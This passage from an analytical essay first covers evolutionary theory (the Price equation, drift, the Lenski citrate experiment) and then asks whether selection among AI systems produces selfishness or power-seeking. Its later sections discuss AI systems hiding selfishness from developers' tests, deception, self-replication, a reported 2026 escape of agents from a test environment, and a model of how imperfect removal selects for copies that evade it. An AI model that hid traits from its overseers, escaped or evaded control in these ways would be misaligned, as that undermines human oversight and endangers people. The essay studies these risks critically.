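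- Δ*zᵢ* is the difference between parent *i* and the average of its own offspring. E(*wᵢ* Δ*zᵢ*) averages these differences over all parents, giving more weight to those with more offspring. This is the transmission term.

The equation follows from these definitions. The average among the offspring is E(*wᵢ*(*zᵢ* + Δ*zᵢ*))/*w̄*, because a parent with twice as many offspring counts twice as much. Multiplying this by *w̄* and subtracting *w̄* *z̄* gives *w̄* Δ*z̄* = E(*wᵢzᵢ*) − *w̄* *z̄* + E(*wᵢ* Δ*zᵢ*). The first two terms on the right are the covariance of *wᵢ* and *zᵢ*.

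Suppose 500 of a population's 1,000 members carry some trait. Carriers leave 1.1 offspring on average and the others leave 1.0, so the next generation has 550 offspring of carriers and 500 of non-carriers. If every offspring resembles its parent, the trait rises from 50% to 550/1,050, or 52.4%. In the Price equation, average fitness is 1.05, the covariance is 0.55 − 1.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, and the transmission term is zero. The change is therefore 0.025/1.05, or about 2.4 percentage points.

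Now suppose 25 of the carriers' 550 offspring (about 4.5%) lose the trait, perhaps because a mutation disables a gene. Then 525 of all 1,050 offspring have it, so the trait hasn't become more common.

| Carriers' offspring that lose the trait | Selection term | Transmission term | Share with the trait in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.025 | 0 | 52.4% |
| 4.5% | +0.025 | −0.025 | 50% |
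| 10% | +0.025 | −0.055 | 47.1% |

Selection favors the trait equally in all three cases, but it spreads in only one of them.

The equation is an identity, so no observation could disprove it. For the same reason, we can't use it to predict which traits selection will favor. If carriers left 1.0 offspring and the others left 1.1, the covariance would be −0.025, the trait would fall to 47.6%, and the equation would still hold. To fill in its terms, we need to know how many offspring each parent left and what those offspring were like. The philosopher Jun Otsuka therefore objects that anyone using it to make a prediction would already need the information they wanted to predict.

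Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compare the Price equation to the footballer's joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. He thinks the equation is valuable because it defines selection for anything with something like parents and offspring, with applications in epidemiology and cosmology. This is a good defense of the equation as a definition, but a formula that holds for so many different things can't be used to predict which traits any of them will end up with.

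To predict further ahead, biologists have to add assumptions that could be false. If carriers in the example keep the same advantage and always pass on the trait, its share reaches 72% after ten generations and 99% after fifty. If the advantage shrinks as the trait becomes common, the trait may stop spreading long before that.

### Why most favored variants disappear

Even if carriers of a variant average 1.1 offspring, some leave three and some leave none, partly by luck. Drift is the change in a population caused by these chance differences, and it matters most when the population is small.

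Suppose the next generation has room for only 100 individuals, and each has a 52.4% chance of being a carrier. Carriers will make up less than half of that generation about 28% of the time, even though selection favors them. With room for 10,000 individuals, this happens about one time in a million.

A new mutation starts in a single individual, however large the population is. Suppose this individual leaves 1.01 offspring on average while everyone else leaves 1, and the actual numbers vary randomly according to a Poisson distribution, as geneticists usually assume. There is a 36% chance that it leaves no offspring and the mutation disappears after one generation. The chance that the mutation has disappeared rises to about 72% after five generations and 83% after ten. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* explains that selection can usually carry a beneficial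 mutation through the population only once it has survived this early stage.

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated that a mutation with an advantage of *s* has a chance of approximately 2*s* of surviving and spreading to the whole population. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore spreads about 2% of the time and disappears the other 98%. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a more general version, 2*s*/ρ², where ρ² is the variance in the number of offspring. If luck plays a larger part and raises the variance from 1 to 4, the same mutation's chance falls to about 0.5%.

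Haldane's rule assumes that the population is large and the advantage small. It must fail for large advantages, since an advantage of 60% would give a probability of 120%. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* tested the rule in simulations of a population of 250,000, with 200,000 runs for each size of advantage. The results were close to 2*s* when *s* was small and fell below it as *s* increased.

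In a population of 1,000 organisms with one copy of each gene, a new mutation with no effect on fitness has a 0.1% chance of spreading to all of them. A mutation with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance, which makes it about 20 times as likely to spread. If the same favored mutation arises separately 100 times, and each has a 2% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 87%. If it arises 200 times, the probability is about 98%. Selection can therefore make an outcome almost certain in a large population where the right mutation keeps arising, but not when the mutation arises only once.

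### Whether selection is a cause

Some philosophers think biologists are mistaken to talk of selection and drift as forces that push populations around. *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection* (Matthen and Ariew, 2002) defends a statistical view, on which the real causes are individual events such as births, infections and captures by predators. On this view, "selection" is a name for a pattern that appears when we add these events up.

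One argument for this view concerns a population with two types of organism. The first type leaves six offspring in a warm year and four in a cold year, and the second type does the reverse. If the types start out equal in number, the first makes up 60% of the population after a warm year and falls back to 50% after a cold one. Each year, one type does better because of the weather, which looks like selection. But if warm and cold years are equally likely and come at random, neither type has an advantage in the long run, which looks like drift. Walsh, Ariew and Matthen conclude that whether a change counts as selection or drift depends on how we model the population.

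The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts only part of this. In models that calculate each generation from the one before, the weather has to count as selection, because treating it as drift gives wrong predictions. In the Price equation, a biologist can count the weather as either selection or drift, depending on whether she includes it when calculating the expected number of offspring.

Defenders of the causal view point to experiments. If a researcher can change the selection acting on a population, or the amount of drift, and the population then evolves differently, selection and drift both seem to be causes in the ordinary sense. A trait can also accompany high fitness without raising it. Suppose the gene for pale petals sits beside a gene for resisting disease. Pale plants leave more offspring, so the covariance between paleness and offspring number is positive, but a pale plant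 without the resistance would do no better than any other plant without it. Godfrey-Smith denies that there is selection for paleness in a case like this, because paleness makes no difference to the number of offspring.

The causal view is more useful when we want to know what would happen under different conditions. If the disease disappeared, the pale plants would lose their lead, and we couldn't have learned that from the covariance. But even if we call selection a cause, we still have to find out why one variant leaves more offspring than another before we can tell how long its advantage will last.

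### Whether biology has laws

Lewontin's conditions and the Price equation don't guarantee particular outcomes, but laws of biology might, if biology had laws of its own. The philosopher John Beatty argues that it has none. In *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis* (1995), he claims that every generalization about living things either is just mathematics, physics or chemistry, or describes a contingent outcome of evolution, meaning one that depends on earlier events that could have gone otherwise.

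A law has to be more than a true generalization. Beatty borrows a standard example: no solid sphere of enriched uranium is 100 meters across, and presumably no solid sphere of gold is either. Only the generalization about uranium reflects a law, because that much uranium would exceed its critical mass, while nothing we know about gold rules out a sphere that size. Beatty thinks biological generalizations are like the one about gold.

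His main example is Mendel's first law. Sexual organisms carry genes in pairs, and under this law half of an organism's eggs or sperm receive one member of each pair and half receive the other. But genes influence how organisms make eggs and sperm, and some genes bias the process so that more than half of the eggs or sperm carry them. The even split is therefore a product of evolution. It already has exceptions, and evolution could make it less common.

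Beatty distinguishes a weaker and a stronger sense in which such rules are contingent. In the weaker sense, a trait that evolution made common can become rare when conditions change. In the stronger sense, evolution can lead from the same starting point to different outcomes even under the same selection pressures. This can happen because useful mutations arise by chance and because a problem often has more than one solution. According to Bergmann's rule, for example, warm-blooded animals in colder climates tend to be larger than others of their species, since large bodies lose heat more slowly. But some species keep warm with thicker fur or burrows instead. Darwin thought that orchids had descended from one original form and had all needed insects to cross-fertilize them. Different parts of the flower evolved to lure or trap insects in different species.

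Elliott Sober, another philosopher of biology, replies in *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology* (1997) that contingent rules don't show that evolution is lawless. He accepts that Mendel's rule holds only because certain conditions came first. But we can put those conditions into a longer statement: *if* a population starts out with this variation, these fitnesses and so on, *then* the rule will hold afterwards. The rule's dependence on history gives us no reason to think that the longer statement depends on it too. This is conditional necessity again, since the conditions may fail.

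Sober's clearest example is a theorem by the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher, which equates the rate at which a population's fitness increases with the amount of a certain kind of genetic variation in fitness. The theorem is a mathematical truth about any population that meets its assumptions. Sober calls it a law because it describes how a whole class of systems changes over time. Beatty disagrees because he thinks laws of nature must be true as a matter of observable fact. He warns against building so much into the "if" part of a law that the "then" part follows by logic alone.

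Sober and Beatty, then, disagree largely about what to call a law. Sober acknowledges this, and says they agree that evolution has no *empirical* laws, meaning laws that we could know only by observation. They differ in substance on what contingency shows, and there Sober has the better argument. He borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Carrier. Near the earth's surface, a body falls with constant acceleration if only gravity acts on it. Parachutists don't refute this law, because air resistance acts on them too. Similarly, exceptions to a biological rule may show only that its conditions don't always hold.

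But winning this argument doesn't let Sober predict what will evolve. Biologists used to argue about how much of molecular evolution is due to drift rather than selection. According to Sober, they agreed on the mathematics of drift but disagreed about whether *N* × *s*, the effective size of the population times the advantage of a variant, is usually much smaller than 1. In a population of 10,000, an advantage of one in a million gives 0.01, so drift dominates, while an advantage of 1% gives 100, so selection does. Both results follow with certainty from the values of *N* and *s*, but biologists can learn those values only by observation.

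Others have looked for a middle position. Creath (2023), in *Biology as involving laws and inconceivable without them*, argues that evolutionary theory does have laws, but statistical ones. Mitchell, in *Pragmatic laws*, instead asks how stable the conditions behind a generalization are, and how strongly they determine the result. Her approach is the most useful for forecasting, because contingent regularities differ greatly in how easily they could change. The genetic code, which cells use to translate genes into proteins, is contingent but very stable. It may have begun as an accident, but changing it now would alter a huge number of proteins at once. That would almost certainly be harmful, so selection keeps the code nearly the same in all living things.

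### Replaying the tape

Experiments can partly answer how often evolution arrives at the same result. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life like a videotape and playing it again. He thought each replay would end differently, and probably without humans. He accepted that laws of nature limit what can evolve, but thought these limits were too loose to determine the details that interest us.

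Gould's idea combines two claims that researchers now separate. The first is that the same starting point can lead to different results. The second is that results depend on earlier steps, so a change in an early step would have altered everything after it. The second could be true even if the first were false, because in a fully deterministic world, identical replays would always end the same way, but a small change at the beginning could still lead to a very different ending.

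The paleontologist Simon Conway Morris thinks Gould exaggerated the role of accident. *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (Conway Morris, 2010) collects cases of convergence, in which lineages have independently evolved similar features. Bacteria and archaea, two ancient groups of single-celled organisms, each evolved a rotating motor that drives a whip-like tail. Members of both groups also evolved similar ways of living in very salty water and in extreme heat. Conway Morris suggests that any microbes on other planets may therefore be more predictable than we would expect.

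These cases refute the idea that every detail of life is a one-time accident. It is less clear what else they show, because a list of convergences includes the lineages that arrived at a solution but not those that faced the same problem and never found it. Ten independent origins are much stronger evidence that a feature tends to evolve if eleven lineages had the opportunity than if ten thousand did. The lineages are also not fully independent trials, since even bacteria and archaea share their basic chemistry, including the genetic code.

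Gould thought nobody could perform his experiment. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount et al., 2018) describes many small versions of it that biologists have since performed with organisms that reproduce quickly. Researchers can start several populations from the same ancestor, keep them in the same conditions, and freeze samples along the way to revive later.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

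The best-known of these experiments began in 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from the same ancestor. Each population lives in its own flask with a limited supply of glucose. The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present.

Fitness rose in all twelve populations. The researchers measure it by mixing evolved bacteria with a competitor and counting the descendants of each, using a harmless genetic marker that makes one kind's colonies red and the other's white. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* reports continued gains up to 60,000 generations in the nine populations they could still test this way. They excluded the other three because the bacteria either no longer formed colonies that could be counted reliably or had evolved to eat citrate,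 which interferes with the test.

Fitness rose in all twelve populations, which is strong evidence that the increase wasn't due to chance. If each population had only a 50% chance of improving, all twelve would improve in about one of every 4,000 experiments. We should also expect this result from Haldane's rule. Many different mutations can help bacteria grow on glucose, and in a large population they arise again and again, so it doesn't matter much that most of them disappear.

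Just before 31,500 generations, a variant that could eat citrate in the presence of oxygen appeared in one population. It grew poorly on citrate at first, but after about 33,000 generations, improved versions became so common that the population grew several times larger. Bacteria that couldn't eat citrate still survived alongside them for some 10,000 generations before dying out. According to *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, none of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability even after 70,000 generations.

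Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, compared two explanations for why the ability to use citrate is so rare. Either could account for one success in twelve. The first was that citrate use requires an extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time. If so, bacteria from early in the population's history should be just as likely to evolve the ability as later bacteria. The second was that earlier mutations had made the ability easier to evolve, in which case later bacteria should be more likely to evolve it.

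To find out, they revived frozen bacteria from different points in this population's history and gave them new chances to evolve the ability.

| Bacteria revived | Cells tested | Cells that evolved citrate use |
|---|---|---|
| The original ancestor | 8.4 trillion | None |
| 60 clones from the first 15,000 generations | 9 trillion | None |

Clones (groups of bacteria each grown from a single cell) from later generations did produce citrate users, and the difference was statistically significant. Blount and colleagues concluded that at least one preparatory mutation had arisen by 20,000 generations. It made citrate use more likely to evolve without raising the bacteria's general mutation rate.

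The replays don't prove that the ancestor could never have evolved the ability directly, because no successes in 8.4 trillion cells is compatible with a success rate of up to about one in 2.8 trillion. Citrate use wasn't inevitable in the prepared bacteria either. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes their mutation rate as "accessible, though still very low". The population's history made the change possible in practice, but chance still strongly affected whether and when it happened.

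Blount later identified some of the steps by sequencing the genomes of 29 clones. The ability to use citrate came from an accidental duplication of a stretch of DNA. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is switched off when oxygen is present. The duplication put a copy next to a genetic switch that is on in those conditions, and further copies then strengthened the effect. At least three branches of the population had coexisted for more than 10,000 generations beforehand, and all three contained bacteria that could evolve citrate use, though not equally readily. This suggests that several earlier mutations had made citrate use easier to evolve.

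Quandt et al., in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, traced part of this preparation to a mutation in a gene called *gltA*, which affects how the cell processes citrate. They found that evolution may have to reverse an earlier change as a new ability appears and improves. A mutation can also help a population now but close off a better option later. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, add that the population had to keep its potential to evolve citrate use until competition subsided.

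### What repeats and what doesn't

*Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* offers an explanation that fits the difference between fitness and citrate use. Some mutations help only in the presence of others, so the order in which mutations arise can affect which later ones are useful. Suppose mutation B is useful only after mutation A, while mutation C is useful only without A. A population that acquires C first may then lose any benefit from A, and so never reach B. The order matters less when a result can build up from many small changes that each help on their own.

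More recent experiments have found both repetition and contingency in the same populations. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* describes bacteria that survived for long periods after using up their food. The populations adapted in very similar ways, but the benefit of many mutations depended on which others the bacteria already had. In *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress*, bacteria with different genetic backgrounds adapted differently to heat. Patton, Meraz and colleagues (2025) found in *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment* that a population's history can also limit how far it splits into different types.

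Evolution also looks more repeatable when we describe its outcomes more broadly. All of Lenski's populations became better at competing in their flasks, but only one did so by eating citrate. Darwin's orchids all get insects to cross-fertilize them, using different parts of the flower. We can fairly safely predict that organisms will get better at whatever helps them reproduce, as long as useful mutations keep arising and offspring inherit them. But to predict that they will do it in one particular way, we need evidence about the alternatives open to them.

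Repeated evolution is therefore evidence that some outcomes are robust among organisms that share conditions and much of their ancestry. Lenski's twelve populations had the same ancestor, the same food and the same kind of flask, so their agreement is evidence mainly about similar bacteria in similar flasks. Convergence between bacteria and archaea is evidence over a much wider range, but they too are cells with the same genetic code, subject to the same chemistry. Even with almost everything held constant, a biologist in 1988 could have predicted with some confidence that all twelve populations would come to outcompete their ancestor, but not whether any of them would evolve the ability to eat citrate, or which one.

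## Whether selection among AI systems must produce power-seeking

Companies copy the AI systems that sell, modify them to make new versions, and withdraw the ones that fail. Competitors imitate whatever works. A population of AI systems can therefore change through selection, as bacteria do, even if no system has the goal of spreading. Two groups of writers argue from this that AI will turn against human interests, but their claims differ greatly in strength.

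The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that the most successful AI systems will likely have undesirable traits such as selfishness. Forrest Landry, Remmelt Ellen and Will Petillo argue that machinery able to sustain itself would "necessarily converge" on human extinction. They call this substrate-needs convergence, after what the machinery's physical material, or substrate, needs to last.

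### From variation to selfishness

Hendrycks starts from Lewontin's conditions, which he calls variation, retention and differential fitness.

- *Variation.* There will probably be many AI systems that differ from one another, since armies, companies and private users want different things.
- *Retention.* New systems resemble earlier ones. Even when developers train a system from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked before.
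- *Differential fitness.* Some kinds of system spread faster than others, because people buy, copy and imitate them more.

AI systems plausibly meet all three conditions, but we can't infer from them which traits will spread. Hendrycks therefore adds the premises that natural selection gives rise to selfish behavior and that it "may be a dominant force in AI development", because competition between companies and between states could weaken efforts to keep AI safe. He infers that the most influential AI agents will likely be selfish.

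Hendrycks can't conclude that selfish AI systems are likely from the premise that selection may dominate AI development. Suppose there is a 30% chance that selection will dominate, and a 90% chance that it will produce selfish systems if it does. The argument then gives a probability of 27%. Hendrycks's conclusion needs the premise that selection will *probably* dominate.

His wording varies elsewhere too. He writes that competitive pressures "will" give rise to agents that deceive others and gain power, but only that this "could" lead to humanity losing control of its future. He also says that unprecedented coordination between countries and companies could prevent the competition, and proposes countermeasures, such as a separate module that blocks any action it classes as immoral. His argument is therefore best read as a claim about what will happen by default, with a rough probability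 attached, rather than a claim that the outcome is unavoidable.

Hendrycks also calls a system "selfish" if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends anything. He says that an AI system that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense. But a program that replaces a payroll clerk needn't seek any power beyond what payroll requires. To infer power-seeking from selfishness, we also need to know that seeking power helps AI systems spread.

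One of his reasons for thinking so is that a system with weaker rules has more options. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable. This advantage depends on good judgment. Suppose breaking the law raises a company's annual profit by 2% if nobody notices, but carries a 5% chance each year of getting caught and losing half the profit. On average, the company loses 0.6% of its profit. A system that could tell the safe occasions from the risky ones would do better, but customers who couldn't check its judgment might still prefer the one that obeys the law.

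Hendrycks also compares an AI system that is easy to switch off with one so entangled in a company's operations that switching it off is impractical. He says that, by definition, a system that doesn't preserve itself is less likely to propagate. But switching off one copy doesn't delete the others, and a system may spread because people can switch it off. If the system that is easy to switch off runs half as many hours per site as the entangled one, but companies install it at three times as many sites, it runs 50% more hours in total. Which system spreads further depends on what the people who install them want.

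His historical evidence is that developers have given up safety features to gain performance. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned for themselves, and even their makers can't fully explain how they work. This change is good evidence that competition can make developers accept less transparency, but it doesn't show that the systems became more selfish.

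Hendrycks then asks whether evolution might make AI systems cooperate with people, as it made some animals cooperate with one another. Animals may help those who can return the favor, but people may one day have little to offer a far more capable system. Animals also help relatives. A gene for helping tends to spread when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely related the two animals are, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, and *c* is the cost to the helper. People and AI systems aren't relatives, so *r* is effectively zero. These are good reasons not to expect friendliness toward people to evolve on its own. But dogs became gentle with people largely because people chose which dogs to breed.

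### The comparison with domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich mainly compare selection among AI systems to domestication. They accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. They think AI development differs from textbook cases of Darwinian evolution in at least four ways.

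- *The source of variation.* Mutations in living things arise without foresight. Designers can introduce changes to an AI system on purpose, and Hendrycks doesn't say whether these or copying errors will matter more.
- *The size of the changes.* Living things mostly evolve by small steps, while engineers can replace a whole design at once.
- *Lines of descent.* An animal inherits its genes from one or two parents, while a company can borrow from many competitors at once.
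- *Who selects.* A predator has no plan for how deer should evolve. Developers choose which systems to keep, and have some idea of what they want.

Borrowing between lineages is weak reassurance. Bacteria exchange genes too, as Boudry and Friederich note, and this helps antibiotic resistance spread. They rightly consider the last difference the most important, because it affects *which* traits spread.

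Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to build, release and withdraw. As Boudry and Friederich put it, GPT-4 didn't compete in the wild and produce GPT-5. Dog breeding met all of Lewontin's conditions, but many breeds became meek and obedient rather than selfish, because breeders often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.

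Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. To show that AI systems will undergo it, he uses Lewontin's broad definition, which includes dog breeding. To show that it produces selfishness, he relies on examples in which nobody is choosing which animals breed, such as lions that kill other males' cubs. Hendrycks says in an appendix that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. The difference doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but it does affect which traits selection favors.

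This objection defeats the inference from Lewontin's conditions to selfishness. It doesn't show that AI systems will be safe, because breeders don't always want gentle animals and have bred some dogs to fight. An army could likewise select AI systems for killing, and Boudry and Friederich would still call them domesticated.

Competition might also prevent developers from selecting the traits they would prefer. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition hasn't always made technology more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, and nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces. So competition doesn't have to erode safety. But both industries were strictly regulated, and a plane crash publicly harms the airline's own customers. A company whose AI harms outsiders in ways that are hard to trace may lose fewer customers. Boudry and Friederich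 accept that AI may be harder to regulate because it has many uses and is hard to understand.

### Traits that breeders can't see

Unlike a dog, an advanced AI system might work out what the people selecting it are looking for. Hendrycks compares such a system to people who behave well only while others can punish them. Societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because some aggressive people hide their aggression when showing it would get them punished.

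Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system that understood its situation might hide its selfishness, but they say the argument is close to circular, since the system must already be selfish to have a reason to hide it. Suppose, for example, that developers test 1,000 systems, ten of which are selfish, and discard the nine that show it. The selfish share falls from 1% to about 0.1%. If the developers then copy all the survivors equally, the share stays the same. It grows only if the hidden selfishness, or something that accompanies it, also leads developers to copy a system more.

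Selection can therefore preserve a hidden trait without explaining where it came from. The system might seek power as a means to some other goal, which is the argument from means and ends again. Boudry and Friederich call such a case dangerous but not Darwinian. They think a Darwinian explanation would require selfishness to build up over many generations without developers managing to reverse it.

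Boudry restated this position in May 2026 in a Quillette essay, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. He was responding to *Evolvable AI* (2026), in which two biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, defend the evolutionary worry. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry accepts the distinction, which closely matches his own, but disagrees with them about how far breeding keeps AI under control and how close an ecosystem scenario is.

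Müller and colleagues argue that developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might affect whether people can control them, whereas farmers bred animals for traits that don't, such as fur color or the taste of their milk. In a longer version of his essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that chess computers have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, so its strength gives it no way to resist. A system that can write software and use the internet is a better test, since the skills that make it useful could also help it evade people, if it had any reason to.

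They also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that improves programs for writing code. It picks a program from its archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues think that methods like this are gradually moving toward an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the tests that mainly determine which programs reproduce. He is right that this is breeding. But the tests measure only coding ability, so another trait could spread if it happened to accompany good coding, just as pale petals can spread when growers breed plants for disease resistance.

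Many people also copy and modify AI systems, especially when a company publishes a model's weights. Müller and colleagues point out that even if the original company selects for obedience, later users may select for evading filters or attacking computers. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding, and that dog breeders' different tastes produced many kinds of dog rather than one selfish kind. This is a good reason to doubt that all AI systems will become alike, but it is less reassuring about the worst of them. If criminals select programs that are hard to shut down, the danger to everyone else is much the same as if that trait had emerged without anyone intending it.

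### Whether deception can pay

Boudry's treatment of deception is harder to defend. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he says that deceptive behavior probably makes a language model less successful, because AI companies respond by retraining it and selecting against that behavior in later versions. In *What Does AI Want?*, he says that nothing about a deployed model's future spread depends on how successfully it deceives anyone. These claims don't fit together well, because if companies act against the deception they detect, avoiding detection affects which behavior persists.

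He has a better argument in the same essay. A moth with false eyes on its wings deceives birds because moths with such wings left more offspring. When a language model lies, the cause may instead be that it learned from human writing, which contains many lies. In that case, the lie isn't evidence of a long history of selection for deception. Müller and colleagues answer in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that deception gives AI systems leverage over people wherever it comes from. They are right about the danger, but if it comes from learning from human writing, it doesn't support the claim that evolution produces it.

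They also argue that people can test only how a complicated AI system behaves, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails catastrophically in one task out of a million, a test of 10,000 tasks would find no failures 99% of the time, but the system would fail about 100 times across 100 million tasks in real use. Boudry replies that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. But a company that misses a flaw can copy it into every installation, whereas a breeder who missed a bad puppy had only one bad dog.

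### How good control has to be

*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research press release about the work by Müller and colleagues, says that any attempt to control reproduction selects for ways to escape control unless the control is perfect, just as bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics. It recommends that human control over the reproduction of AI systems be "absolute and complete".

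Suppose a million copies of a program are spreading by themselves, and 100 of them are good at evading removal. In each round, defenders remove 99% of the ordinary copies and half of the evasive ones. The survivors then multiply tenfold.

| Round | Ordinary copies | Evasive copies | Evasive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 99,990 | 500 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 9,999 | 2,500 | 20% |
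| 3 | about 1,000 | 12,500 | 93% |

The total number of copies falls at first, so the defenders seem to be winning, but by the third round nearly all the remaining copies are evasive and their number is growing fivefold each round. If the survivors instead multiply by only 1.5 between rounds, evasive copies still make up 93% of the total after three rounds, but only about 42 of them remain, and their number keeps falling.

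So imperfect control can select for evasion and still succeed. To eliminate the copies, defenders have to remove each kind faster than it reproduces, before a better evader appears. This is hard when copies are numerous and varied, which is why preventing copies from spreading is much easier than removing them later.

Boudry expects that some AI systems will eventually escape and reproduce on their own, and he supports a ban on releasing systems that can. But he doubts that this would end the world. He compares them to computer viruses, which defenders have fought for decades without a catastrophe, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The comparison with parasites is weaker than it looks, because we mostly see the hosts that survived. Boudry also mentions an exception to his broader rule that predators rarely wipe out their prey, since our ancestors hunted several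 large animals to extinction. He answers that obedient AI systems could help people hunt down the escaped ones, though whether that works depends on which systems are more capable.

Escaped systems would also start with the traits people had bred into them. One reader of *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* pointed out that feral dogs, unlike wolves, descend from animals that people bred, and still wag their tails. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated plants and animals return to the wild, notes that domestication often makes organisms worse at surviving there, but that many survive anyway. This suggests that bred-in obedience could slow the evolution of selfishness, though further selection might remove that obedience.

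### Systems that copy themselves

Boudry and Friederich think that selfishness would probably evolve if AI systems copied themselves without supervision, differed in ways they passed on to their copies, and competed for computing power and money over many generations. Experiments in a sealed digital world called Tierra lend this some support. Small programs there copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and some became parasites on others without anyone designing them to. This shows that exploitation can evolve in software, but living off another program's code is very different from seeking power over people.

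AI systems can already do some of what these conditions require. Müller and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues (2025), in which systems built on language models copied themselves without explicit instructions, and by Air and colleagues (2026), in which language models copied themselves onto other computers by exploiting security flaws. Müller and colleagues say this ability makes a transition to an ecosystem possible, though they don't claim that the systems evolved it.

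The experiments weaken the assumption that AI systems can reproduce only when people copy them. But if the copies are identical, selection cannot favor some over others. Boudry and Friederich put most computer viruses in this category, because the viruses multiply without mutating. The copies would also have to keep finding computers to run on while the owners of those computers tried to remove them.

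A reader of *What Does AI Want?* argued that an incident in July 2026 had already erased the line between domesticated and feral AI. Agents running on OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can get past the limits people set, but escaped agents are not yet a feral population. To become one, they would have to keep producing new agents on their own. For selection to change them, the new agents would also have to inherit differences that affected how well they spread.

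The distinction between a breeder and an ecosystem will be of little use to regulators unless they can measure it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing the whole arrangement in which a model operates, not just the model. Regulators could measure how many lasting copies each copy makes without human help. If that number is below one, the population dies out unless people keep adding to it, but if it is above one, the population can grow, at least until it runs short of computers.

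### Substrate-needs convergence

The press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research also goes beyond "likely". It says that because AI systems and people share resources, an efficient self-replicating system will "sooner or later" divert some that we need to survive. Landry, Ellen and Petillo defend a more general claim of this kind, about machinery that can maintain and reproduce itself, including its mines, factories and power stations, without people. Their argument has three main steps.

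1. The machinery affects its surroundings in more ways than any control system can track and correct.
2. Some of these uncontrolled effects help parts of the machinery last longer or multiply. Those parts become more common, and so do their effects.
3. The conditions that help such machinery persist are incompatible with the conditions people need, so over time the machinery makes the world uninhabitable for them.

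The argument doesn't require the machinery to want power, or anything else, so it isn't really an argument that AI systems with goals must *seek* power. If it works, the machinery would still end up controlling the resources that people depend on, even if its makers gave it good goals. The argument applies only to machinery that sustains itself, so people could avoid the outcome by never building any.

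Each step claims that something is impossible, and each claim is easy to confuse with a weaker one. The first step depends on the claim that no controller can keep the effects of a worldwide industrial system *that matter to human survival* within safe limits. This doesn't follow from the weaker, plausible claim that no controller can track *every* effect of such a system, because a controller can work without tracking everything, as a thermostat keeps a room warm without following each molecule of air.

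The second step requires that nothing can permanently stop self-reinforcing changes from building up, not just that such changes sometimes happen. Haldane calculated that most new variants with a small advantage disappear by chance, and in the Price equation example, losses in transmission held a favored trait in check. If useful variants keep arising, one may eventually succeed, but how often they arise and how well they survive depend on how the particular system works.

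The third step requires that the machinery cannot persist in a world where people can live. Machines and people do have different needs. Some steps in making computer chips use temperatures and gases that would kill a person, and oxygen and moisture corrode many metals. But factories keep the lethal conditions indoors, and computers run well in ordinary offices, so having different ideal conditions doesn't make coexistence impossible. For the argument to work, selection would have to keep pushing the machinery toward its own ideal conditions, across the whole planet, even after conditions people could tolerate were already good enough for it.

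### Error correction and opposing pressures

A machine could protect its design from change by keeping several copies and comparing them. Suppose it keeps three, checks them once a day, and restores any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted between checks, the chance that two or more are corrupted at the same check is about 3 in a trillion. Over 500 years of daily checks, this adds up to about one in 1.8 million. With five copies, three would have to be corrupted to outvote the rest, and the chance over the same period is about one in 550 billion.

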